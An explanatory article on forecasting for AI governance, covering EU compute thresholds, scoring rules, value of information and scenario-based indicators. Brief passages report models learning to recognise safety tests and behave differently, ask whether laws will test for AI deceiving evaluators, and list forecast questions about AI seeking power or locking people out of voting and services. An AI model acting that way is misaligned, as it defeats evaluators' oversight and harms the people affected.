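# Forecasting for AI governance: which quantities to track and how to forecast them

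## What governance forecasts are and how they are scored

Forecasting for AI governance means making numerical predictions about future facts that bear on public decisions about artificial intelligence, such as how much computing power companies will use to train their next systems, whether a company will keep a safety promise, or whether a parliament will pass a bill. A forecaster states a probability or a range, someone writes down in advance how the outcome will be judged, and the forecast is scored once the outcome is known. Meteorologists have worked this way since at least the 1950s, but the practice is much newer in AI policy.

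### A staffing decision

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that make general-purpose AI models. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on a company if training its model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Office has to decide how many people it needs to supervise the models above that threshold.

Each model adds to the Office's work, because the company notifies the Office and staff then discuss with the company how it assesses and reduces risks. The European Commission calls these discussions technical compliance dialogues in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has also had powers to compel companies. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that it can demand documents, evaluate a model directly (including its source code),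 and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The Office had more than 140 staff shortly before those powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Commission figures from a parliamentary reply reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 staff. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), reported that the Office was adding 38 people.

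Whether that is enough depends on how many models there will be. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, with a middle estimate of 165. If every model stays under supervision and one official can keep up with four models, a made-up ratio, supervision would require 26 officials on the low estimate, 42 on the middle one and 77 on the high one. The number of officials needed depends as much on this ratio as on the number of models. Christoph reports that the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, which would be nearly one person per model on Kumar and Manning's middle estimate.

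Their count includes some models that would fall outside the Act because they never reach the European market. Still, they warn that underestimating the number could leave regulators without the capacity to apply their own rules, or with rules that burden far more companies than intended. Regulators could hire more staff, or the Commission could change the threshold.

### Training compute and the 10^25 line

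A developer trains a model by running it over a large body of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, along the way. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations the computers perform in that process. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

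People often confuse FLOP with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference with an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Running for a week, or 604,800 seconds, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 53,000 chip-weeks, or about 4,100 chips running for thirteen weeks. Real training runs need more because chips fall short of their rated speed. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* estimates that training at this scale costs tens of millions of euros.

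A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. Lawmakers would presumably rather regulate dangerous models directly, but nobody can test a model before it exists, whereas a company knows its compute budget before training starts. Under the Act, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without seeing trade secrets, and that the threshold spares small firms, which cannot afford such large training runs. Most importantly, models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts its data, and better prediction tends to bring more capability.

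The link is loose, though, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Improvements made after the main training run can also raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler therefore want thresholds to serve as a first filter, and tests of the model itself to determine what safeguards it needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

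According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can amend the threshold as technology changes.

Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that pace the largest training runs grow tenfold every 20 months, so a fixed threshold that once covered only the very largest models soon covers many ordinary ones. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, concludes that regulators who rely on a compute threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

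### From a worry to a question

The number of models above the line is a *strategic variable*, meaning a quantity or event whose value would change what a government, company or funder should do about AI. Many interesting quantities are not strategic variables. If the AI Office would hire forty people whether the count came to 100 or 300, the count is not strategic for the hiring decision, however accurate the forecast.

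Often nobody can observe the strategic variable itself, so forecasters use an *indicator*, an observable measure that stands in for the variable or moves before it. For example, companies rarely publish their training compute. One indicator for it is Epoch AI's list of publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Even the present value of this variable is uncertain. A version of the list that runs to mid-2025 has 33 models, and Epoch AI rates only nine of those estimates as high-precision. It names another 22 models that are probably below the threshold but that it cannot confidently rule out.

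A *forecast question* fixes what people are to predict and by when. Its *resolution criteria* are the written rules that settle what counts as the outcome. A real case is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which asks whether anyone will train a model on at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027, with separate answers for American and other developers. The question itself fits in one line. Most of the work went into the rules underneath:

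- A developer's own statement about its compute takes precedence. Without one, Epoch AI's estimate decides, and if Epoch AI stops publishing estimates, the organisers consult experts.
- The model's publication date must fall on or before 31 May 2027.
- Epoch AI's confidence rating makes no difference, so an estimate marked "speculative" settles the question as firmly as any other.
- If it later emerges that a model published before the question opened had already passed 10^27, the organisers void the question.

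When a developer discloses nothing, the question falls back on Epoch AI's estimate, so a forecaster has to predict that estimate, which can differ from what the developer actually did.

Forecasters usually start from a *base rate*, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. If an agency published its guidance on time in 6 of its last 20 attempts, the base rate for punctual guidance is 30%. The hard part is deciding which events count as the same kind. Two careful forecasters can get different base rates if one includes the agency's guidance on food labelling and the other counts only its guidance on technology.

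Forecasters commonly predict a quantity, as opposed to a yes-or-no event, with a *90% interval*, a range they expect to contain the true value nine times in ten. One example is Kumar and Manning's interval of 103 to 306, which leaves a 10% chance that the count falls outside it. A regulator who read only the middle estimate would not see that chance.

### The Brier score

The usual score for yes-or-no questions carries the name of the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write each probability as a number p between 0 and 1, and each outcome o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over N questions,

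Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so someone who knows nothing can get 0.25 on any set of yes-or-no questions by answering 50% to each.

Because the gap between forecast and outcome is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. For example, if a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and says 80%, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she says 100% instead, it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse. In general, a forecaster who believes q and says p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her choice of p affects only the first term, which is smallest when p = q.

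### Calibration and telling events apart

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them happen. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be almost useless.

Imagine 100 questions about whether particular bills will pass, of which 20 do. Three forecasters answer all of them.

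| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the base rate | 20% for all 100 bills | Yes | 0.16 |
| Sorts the bills | 80% for 20 bills, of which 16 pass; 5% for the other 80, of which 4 pass | Yes | 0.07 |
| Sorts the bills and overclaims | 100% for the same 20 bills, 0% for the same 80 | No | 0.08 |

The base-rate forecaster is exactly calibrated, but she gives every bill the same probability, so her forecasts don't help a minister decide which bills to prepare for. The second forecaster is equally well calibrated and can also tell likely bills from unlikely ones, an ability statisticians call discrimination. This ability accounts for all of the improvement in score from 0.16 to 0.07.

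The overclaimer discriminates just as well as the second forecaster, and his false certainty adds only 0.01 to his Brier score, so he easily beats the calibrated base-rate forecaster. Yet four bills he called impossible became law, and a minister who believed him would not have prepared for any of them. An average score can hide the errors that matter most to a decision, which is a reason to check calibration separately.

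Scores also depend on the questions. A forecaster who always gives the base rate scores 0.25 if half the events happen, 0.16 if a fifth do, and about 0.02 if one in fifty does. A score of 0.05 would therefore be excellent on the first set of questions and poor on the last, so comparing two forecasters is fair only when they answered the same questions.

Intervals need another check, which is counting how many contain the true value. A forecaster can reach nine in ten by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one, so the check must also consider width. One can also turn an interval into yes-or-no questions. If Kumar and Manning leave 5% on each side of their range, they give a 5% chance to a count above 306, and a count of 320 would earn them a penalty of (0.05 − 1)² ≈ 0.90 on that question.

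Scoring forecasters reliably takes many resolved questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 20 events an 80% chance, 16 should happen on average, but by luck the number will fall anywhere from 14 to 18 about five times in six. A forecaster whose "80%" events really happen 70% of the time would average 14, so twenty questions cannot reliably separate the two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of predictions about human-level AI, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

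### Where forecasts come from and who uses them

There are three broad ways to make a forecast. Extending a trend means measuring how fast something has changed and assuming it will keep changing at that rate. Modelling causes means breaking a quantity into the factors that drive it, forecasting each one, and combining the results. Collecting judgement means asking specialists or practised generalists for their probabilities and pooling them.

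Real forecasts often combine these methods. To project model counts, Epoch AI built a causal model with six inputs, including spending on the largest training run and the price of computing, and extended past trends for most of them. As a check, it asked 13 of its staff to estimate two of the inputs. It also checked electricity use and found that two of its three scenarios implied an unreasonable demand for power in 2030, so it cut the investment figures.

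Much of this work happens outside government, at organisations such as Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Kumar and Manning did theirs. RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs a platform where trained forecasters answer policy questions with probabilities and written reasons (RAND, 2025). Other researchers survey panels of experts. The intended users are regulators, legislators, security planners, funders and AI companies.

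Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a probability alone doesn't show whether any action would change it. They recommend *conditional forecasts*, which give the probability of one event if another happens. For the AI Office, a forecast of how many models there will be if the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26 is more useful than an unconditional forecast.

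### The order of the work

The AI Office's problem shows the sequence. First someone *lists* the quantities that might matter, such as the number of models, the hours each evaluation takes, the number of companies that will refuse to cooperate, and the date of the next change to the law. The list will be longer than any team can follow, so the team has to *choose*. A good guide is the *value of information*, meaning how much learning an answer is expected to improve a later forecast or decision. For example, learning the hours per evaluation might change the staffing estimate more than a better count of models would.

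Next the team must *define* the quantity it chose. For example, it must decide whether two versions of one model count once or twice, and whether a model that only Chinese customers can use counts at all. It does this before the *forecast* because a different definition can change the answer by more than any improvement in method. Once the outcomes are known, the team *checks* its probabilities and intervals against them and corrects its method.

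The last step is to *act*, and much of this should be done before the outcome is known. The Office could agree today to open twenty new posts if the count of models passes 120 by the end of 2027. The 120 would then be a *trigger*, an indicator value fixed in advance at which a stated action follows. Recruiting and training people who can evaluate an advanced model takes time, so the trigger must be well below the number of models the existing staff can handle.

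## Listing the quantities that could matter

An office with a single decision to make, like the AI Office with its hiring, can list most of the relevant quantities in an afternoon, but it will probably miss those outside its expertise. Researchers have looked for those in two ways. Some ask which unknowns matter most in theories of how AI could change the world. Others imagine several futures and work backward from each to quantities that can be measured.

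### Starting from theory

Kokotajlo and Nabeshima (2021), in *Poll*, asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum with a long interest in the risks of advanced AI, which variables matter most for predicting and influencing how AI turns out. They offered five to begin with:

- *Timelines*: when AI will start to change the world drastically.
- *Alignment tax*: how much harder it will be to build a powerful AI that is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what people want, than one that isn't.
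- *Homogeneity*: whether developers will build all the most powerful systems in the same way.
- *Unipolar or multipolar*: whether one organisation or many will control those systems.
- *Takeoff speed*: how quickly AI will improve once it becomes powerful.

Each of these quantities could change what people do. Nabeshima argued that a low alignment tax would leave developers with little reason to build an unaligned system, so research that lowers the tax is worth funding. Kokotajlo wrote that building systems that are good at bargaining becomes more important if many organisations control powerful AI. If every developer uses the same methods, their systems are more likely to be all aligned or all misaligned.

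The thread collected 28 answers, including the original five. Kokotajlo added the question of whether influential people will take the danger seriously. Readers added questions about whether data, computing power or new ideas will limit progress, and whether things will go seriously wrong before they go irreversibly wrong. The alignment tax came first with 18 points and the one-or-many question second with 10, while timelines got 4 and takeoff speed 3. These scores are weak evidence of importance, since few people voted and strong votes counted for more than ordinary ones. Kokotajlo noticed that readers had downvoted the one-or-many question before someone gave it a strong upvote.

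The thread also gives two good reasons to leave even an important variable off a list. One is that a forecast would not much help anyone decide what to do, which is why the organisers ruled out questions such as whether AI will be aligned in the distant future. The other is that nearly everyone would give the same answer, so a forecast would add little. Steven Byrnes, another participant, suggested asking how far advanced AI will depend on unusual hardware, because governments could control a rare chip more easily than a common one. Kokotajlo objected that the answer was too predictable, saying he would bet on less than a tenfold speed advantage over the hardware that other major AI companies use.

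Maas's literature review *Advanced AI Governance* is broader than the poll. It sorts research by "strategic parameters", features of the world that largely determine what kind of problem AI governance is. The technical parameters include timelines and the difficulty of alignment, which the poll also covers. Deployment parameters concern who will build advanced AI and how: where the researchers, chips and data are, who controls the supply chain, and how cautious the developers are. Governance parameters include public trust in developers, the laws that will apply by default, and the state's capacity to enforce them.

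None of the 28 answers in the poll was about whether a government would have enough skilled staff to enforce its own rules, which is the problem the AI Office faces. A list built from theories about the technology tends to miss questions like this. Maas's review has a different weakness as a starting point. He wrote it to organise a literature, so a single heading can cover dozens of unknowns, many without a unit or a date.

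### From scenarios to measures

Governments have shortened such lists by asking which unknowns would lead to very different futures. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses six "critical uncertainties", factors that its officials judged both highly influential and highly uncertain: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. An earlier version from 2023 used five. Officials defined two extreme outcomes for each of the five, which gave 32 combinations. They discarded the implausible ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose five scenarios.

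In the 2026 edition the Office separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects jobs. A finance ministry planning unemployment benefits needs to track displacement and could be badly misled by adoption figures. But the Office gives no probabilities for its scenarios and scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5 using verbal descriptions, so an official cannot easily tell which scenario the world is heading towards.

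The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, ran a forecasting project called Foretell. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes the procedure using three scenarios for 2025. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions between the United States and China rise, the economy deteriorates and the AI industry relies on defence funding. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions fall and the industry booms with a remote, global workforce. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions rise and the industry booms, so economic and security goals repeatedly conflict. CSET left out a scenario with falling tensions and a declining industry because the experts it consulted thought it unlikely.

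CSET then worked through five steps:

1. Analysts broke each scenario into *predictors*, the nearer trends that would lead to it, such as rising US-China tensions or more commercial spending on AI research.
2. For each predictor they chose *metrics* that someone could look up. Tensions had four: US-China trade, American visas for Chinese people with extraordinary ability, Americans' unfavourable views of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.
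3. They collected each metric's past values and asked the crowd, about 1,000 registered forecasters who were mostly graduate students, to predict the next ones.
4. They extended the past values with a standard statistical method and measured the gap between that projection and the crowd's forecast. CSET calls this gap the *trend departure*.
5. They put the gaps on a common scale, averaged them for each predictor, and compared the results with the scenarios.

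US-China trade shows how the scale works. The crowd expected trade of $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. The projection's 95% interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 142 / 156 ≈ 0.9. In 2019, actual trade was $109 billion below its projection and the interval was $71 billion wide, so the departure was 109 / 71 ≈ 1.5. The 2019 departure was larger despite the smaller dollar gap because trade had been steadier before 2019, which made the interval narrower.

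The other three measures of tension had departures of 1.1 for visas, 0.5 for public opinion and 0 for airspace. With trade included, the unweighted average is 0.6. An analyst who thinks trade matters most might give it 50% of the weight, visas and public opinion 20% each, and airspace 10%, which raises the average to 0.8.

The last step links the forecasts back to the scenarios:

| Predictor | Departure from trend | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Balance |
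|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tensions | +0.6 | For | Against | For |
| Defence Department spending on AI research | +0.2 | For | Against | For |
| Commercial spending on AI research | +0.2 | Against | For | For |
| Skilled migration | −0.3 | For | Against | No bearing |
| Remote technology work | +5.2 | Against | For | No bearing |

Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were nearly tied. That conclusion gives little weight to the very large figure for remote work, which rests on one metric, jobs for remote software engineers, in the first year of the pandemic. Averaging the departures instead, with those against a scenario counted as negative, puts Virtually Integrated first at about 0.9, followed by Tense Balance at 0.3 and Domestic & Securitized at −0.9. CSET deliberately did not calculate this average, warning that with so few measures it would magnify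 errors in how analysts had chosen and weighted them.

The method can also miss a scenario that a continuing trend could bring about, because it measures only departures from the trend. If tensions had been rising steadily for ten years and the crowd expected ten more years of the same, the departure would be zero. The method is much better at alerting analysts to a change in a trend than at estimating the probability of a scenario.

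The approach continued after CSET handed Foretell to a larger programme called INFER in January 2022. RAND relaunched the platform in 2024 as the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which hosted the question about models above 10^27 FLOP. The initiative's *Issue Decomposition* traces the idea to Peter Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who proposed using clusters of short-term questions to show early which imagined future is emerging.

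### Letting the people in the debate choose

CSET's analysts decided what to measure in Foretell's first trial. If policymakers think about the issue differently, good forecasts of those measures won't help them. *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021) therefore began with 17 experts from the Defense Department, industry and universities who disagreed about the future of the department's relationship with Silicon Valley. Page used interviews to identify six factors that might affect the relationship and two ways of judging its health, then chose 19 metrics to represent them. Both the experts and a crowd of 382 people forecast all 19.

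Ten experts (the optimists) expected the relationship to improve over five years, and seven (the doubters) expected it to stay the same or get worse. The two groups' forecasts differed by a statistically significant amount on three metrics, and on all three the crowd was closer to the doubters. For example, the optimists expected five large technology companies to have $1.9 billion a year in Defense Department contracts by mid-2024, while the doubters and the crowd both expected $1.4 billion. With 19 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so three significant differences are suggestive at best.

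Page also found that nearly half of the optimists, but none of the doubters, thought a stronger American technology sector would improve the relationship. They disagreed about cause and effect, so even a perfect forecast of technology revenues would not have settled the disagreement.

An exercise like this can also shorten the list. Chinese military aggression could not explain why the optimists and the doubters disagreed, because the optimists did not consistently expect more of it than the doubters did. This was surprising, since some 82% of the experts thought more aggression would bring the department and Silicon Valley closer.

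### Promises, laws and government practice

Forecasters have more good questions about what AI systems can do than about whether companies will keep their promises or legislatures will act. Questions about companies and legislatures may be more useful to people with a political strategy. If advocates who want Congress to require safety tests have to estimate the probability that it will, they may find that their plan assumes more influence than they have.

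Company promises are hard to turn into forecasting questions because many are so vague that it is difficult to show a company has broken them. Earlier versions of Google DeepMind's safety framework described protections that "may" apply to a model. Anthropic promised security that would make it "unlikely" for attackers without state backing to steal its models, but gave no probability.

Forecasters have drafted questions that try to avoid this problem. One was whether, by the end of 2025, the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors would fill every seat it was entitled to fill, with at least two directors who were experts in AI safety or security. The public could check most of that, though it is weak evidence of how the company behaves under commercial pressure. A more direct question applies only if, by the end of 2026, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI has built a model that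 reaches OpenAI's "critical" level for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The question is whether at least one company with such a model will break a safety commitment by the end of 2027. Formally weakening the commitment would count as breaking it.

Two more questions concern American law. By the end of 2028, will it require outside tests before the public release of some AI systems, and block the release of any that cross a danger threshold until they pass further tests? If so, will the outside tests have to check whether a system intentionally deceives its evaluators? The second question can be scored only if the law exists, so a forecaster who gives the law a 10% chance should expect her answer about deception to go unscored nine times in ten.

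Governments' own use of AI is harder to see. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) looks for signs of it by running more than 3,000 public documents from ten American and Chinese sources through software that detects AI-written text. The software flagged almost nothing in documents from 2021. By 2026, four of the ten sources had statistically significant signs of AI writing. One was China's internet regulator, where the average share of flagged text was 13%.

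The detector found no signal in the two American sources closest to AI policy, but one of them, the White House science office, contributed only five documents in 2026. Such detectors can also make mistakes, and the company that sells this one helped fund the work. Even so, the method covers agencies that official disclosure doesn't, since the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from publishing lists of their AI uses.

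The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) tracks how far countries' AI policies have moved from general commitments to concrete action. Its evidence includes draft instruments and guidelines as well as laws, so progress on the index doesn't necessarily mean that a country is enforcing any rules.

### Why the deepest variables are hard to measure

The alignment tax, which is how much harder it is to build a powerful aligned system than a powerful unaligned one, came first in the 2021 poll. It is among the hardest of the listed variables to observe because neither system exists yet. Researchers can measure the tax on current models, but they don't know whether it will stay similar as models improve.

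Testing may also get less reliable. Fattahi's (2026) summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists, among the report's findings, that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. A clean test result could then mean either that a model is safe or that it recognised the test. The Government Office for Science also expects safety to become harder to evaluate as systems become more capable.

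Many outcomes depend on a deep variable, but each also depends on other things, so the variable is hard to infer from any one outcome. A year without serious accidents might mean that alignment is easy, but it might also mean that companies were careful, that nobody gave AI much responsibility, or that the accidents stayed secret. Spending on chips is far easier to observe, because companies report it in their accounts, but it is several steps removed from whether AI will be safe.

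Sarma and colleagues rate the signals people use to judge where AI is heading, and the ratings fit this pattern. Computing power and investment get "high" for robustness, meaning the signals are consistent and independent. Predictions of when human-level AI will arrive and forecasts of its economic effects get "low".

Sarma and colleagues include the deep variables by attaching an observable measure to each big disagreement. Without these variables, the list would be mostly about chips. For takeoff speed, they would track the share of AI research done by AI systems. To judge whether more computing power will keep producing better models, they would track whether capability keeps rising as training runs become more expensive. Each measure can change how likely an answer seems without settling the question.

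How much warning an indicator gives depends partly on how fast it changes. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software tasks that the best models can complete alone about half the time. The Government Office for Science reports that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It therefore doubled roughly every three months. At that pace, a government that planned to act when the length reached eight times its present value would have about nine months to prepare.

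The candidates below come from both routes, and the warning times are rough estimates.

| Area | Quantity | Decision it serves | Available indicator | How early it would warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Number of models above 10^25 FLOP | How many evaluators to hire | Epoch AI's list of models | Late, because models join the list after release |
| Compute | Spending on computing power | When to raise a compute threshold | Capital spending in company accounts | A year or more, because companies pay for data centres before training models in them |
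| Capability | Length of tasks AI can complete alone | When to tighten rules for AI agents | METR's estimates | Months, at the recent pace |
| Capability | Help with biological or cyber attacks | Whether to demand safeguards before release | Tests by developers and government institutes | Weeks or months if testers get early access, otherwise none |
| Company behaviour | Whether companies keep safety promises | Whether to replace promises with law | Changes to published safety frameworks | Some warning if a company weakens the text first, none for a secret breach |
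| Company behaviour | Share of AI research done by AI | How quickly regulators must be able to react | Companies' own reports | Possibly the earliest sign of rapid progress, but companies hold the data |
| Policy | A US law requiring outside tests | Whether testing organisations should expand | Progress of bills through Congress | Months to years |
| Policy | Whether governments act on their commitments | Which regulators a funder should support | *Global Index on Responsible AI* | Late, because it records action already taken |
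| Policy | Government use of AI | Which agencies auditors should examine | AI-written text in public documents | Late, but perhaps before official disclosure |
| Geopolitics | US-China tensions | Whether to change export controls or seek safety talks | Trade, visas and airspace incidents, with crowd forecasts | One to three years, if the forecasts are good |
| Public response | Trust in AI companies | When to propose new rules | Repeated opinion polls | Unclear, because one accident could change opinion in days |

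## Choosing which quantities deserve measurement

A team that can follow four or five quantities well has to drop most of the eleven candidates above. The usual standard for choosing is value of information, a theory that Ronald Howard of Stanford University invented in 1966, according to *The Value of Information in War*. A quantity may greatly improve a forecast without helping anyone make a decision.

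### Value for a forecast

Suppose a health ministry fears that criminals will use AI to shut down its hospitals' computers by the end of 2028. It gives this event, U, a 10% chance. Next year a government testing institute will report whether any public model can carry out such an attack without human help. The ministry sees a 30% chance that the institute will report that one can. This outcome, C, would lead the ministry to raise its estimate of U to 20%.

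These numbers already determine what the ministry should believe if C doesn't happen. Today's 10% has to equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is:

0.10 = 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × P(U given not C)

So P(U given not C) is 0.04 / 0.70, or about 5.7%. This holds even if C doesn't cause any attacks, as long as the two tend to occur together.

Before the report, the ministry's expected Brier score on U is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. Afterwards it is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 if C happens and 0.057 × 0.943 ≈ 0.054 if it doesn't, which averages to 0.0857. Learning whether C happens therefore improves the expected score by 0.0043, or about 5%.

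Researchers more often measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which for a yes-or-no event with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The unit is the bit. Entropy is 1 bit at 50%, where uncertainty is greatest, and zero when the outcome is certain. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one answer reduces the entropy of another:

I(U; C) = H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U given C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U given not C))

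For the ministry this is 0.469 − 0.30 × 0.722 − 0.70 × 0.316 ≈ 0.031 bits, or 6.7% of the original 0.469. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) defines value of information with the same formula. The base of the logarithm is worth checking, because the sample code in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* labels its output as bits but uses base 10, and would return about 0.009 here.

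Either way, a report that could double the ministry's estimate removes only 5 to 7% of the ministry's uncertainty. Most of the real indicators discussed below remove less.

### Value for a decision

Decision analysts usually use "value of information" to mean the benefit of learning an outcome before making a choice, as *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes it. Suppose an attack would cost the hospitals 100 million euros, and the ministry can prevent that loss by spending 15 million on better security. Without the report, the expected loss is 10 million, so a ministry that cares only about average cost would not spend the 15 million.

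If the ministry waits for the report, it spends the 15 million after C, because the expected loss is then 20 million. Without C, the expected loss is 5.7 million, so it does nothing. Its average cost is 0.30 × 15 + 0.70 × 5.7 = 8.5 million, 1.5 million less than before, so it should pay up to 1.5 million for the report.

If the security work costs 25 million, the report is worth nothing to the ministry. Even after C the expected loss is only 20 million, so the ministry won't do the work, whatever the report contains. The report is also worth nothing if the work costs less than 5.7 million, because the ministry should then do it anyway. The report is worth most, 3 million, when the work costs exactly 10 million and the ministry has no reason to prefer either option.

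A rarer but stronger signal can be worth more when action is expensive. Suppose the police have a 1% chance of finding a detailed plan for the attack, and finding one would raise the estimate of U to 90%.

| | Institute's report | Police discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the signal | 30% | 1% |
| P(U) with the signal | 20% | 90% |
| P(U) without it | 5.7% | 9.2% |
| Improvement in expected Brier score | 0.0043 | 0.0065 |
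| Mutual information | 0.031 bits | 0.026 bits |
| Value if action costs 15 million | 1.5 million | 0.75 million |
| Value if action costs 25 million | 0 | 0.65 million |

The police signal ranks above the report by Brier score but below it by mutual information, though both are standard measures of the same thing. Dai and colleagues also warn that measures can rank the same questions differently. The ranking by decision value depends on what would be lost by acting, which the other two measures leave out.

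Forecasting teams should therefore ask the official who will use a forecast what she would do after each possible answer. If her plans never change, the quantity is not a strategic variable for her. Few teams seem to ask. According to *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, many people in effective altruism enjoy reading forecasts, but it is unclear how many change their decisions because of them, even though the movement champions careful reasoning about how to do good.

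### Asking experts what would change their minds

When a danger is large and vague, someone first has to work out which questions to forecast. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to do this systematically in *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They wanted early indicators for their "ultimate question" of whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

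They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts on general questions. Each interview took about an hour and built a tree:

1. The interviewee gave a probability for the ultimate question.
2. The interviewee suggested events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot.
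3. The interviewee chose the best one, added detail, and gave a new probability for extinction if it happened.
4. Supposing that it had happened, the interviewee repeated the exercise for a later date, such as 2050, and then for a third.

Each event is a branching point, and each path through the tree is one way the danger could become clearer over time. The interviewers offered $1,000 for any event that led to one of the most valuable questions.

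A separate team then turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. One expert worried that AI could leave many people without control over their lives in some important administrative area. The question writers replaced this with a list of measurable events, any one of which would count if it happened by 2030. The list included AI systems stopping at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, and AI systems cutting off more than 10% of a country's population from parts of the internet for three months.

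Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the chance of extinction below 1%, rated the questions. After a quick first round to shorten the list, they spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Many struggled at first, and their answers sometimes implied that the event and extinction together were more likely than extinction overall. The ministry would make the same mistake if it gave U a 10% chance overall but gave C a 30% chance and U a 40% chance after C, since the chance of both would then be 12%. The survey software prompted the forecasters to revise such answers.

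McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by mutual information, then divided the score by the entropy of each person's estimated probability of extinction. The result is the share of the person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. For the ministry's report, this share is 6.7%. Without the division, sceptics would appear to learn almost nothing from any question, because someone who gives extinction a 0.25% chance, the panel's average, has only 0.025 bits of uncertainty to remove.

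The superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve around 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in forty). Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but that gap was not statistically significant. Nine of the 13 interview questions that reached this stage were rated more informative than all ten platform questions.

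The table lists the five winners, the three best platform questions from the same ratings, and one more interview question. The last column comes from a separate group of 11 people who worked on AI risk. They gave extinction a 17% chance on average, and each rated only a few questions.

| Question | Origin | Superforecasters' score | Concerned experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% | Not rated |
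| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the method behind modern AI, doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI by 2050 because it sought power | Interviews | 1.59% | 3.00% |
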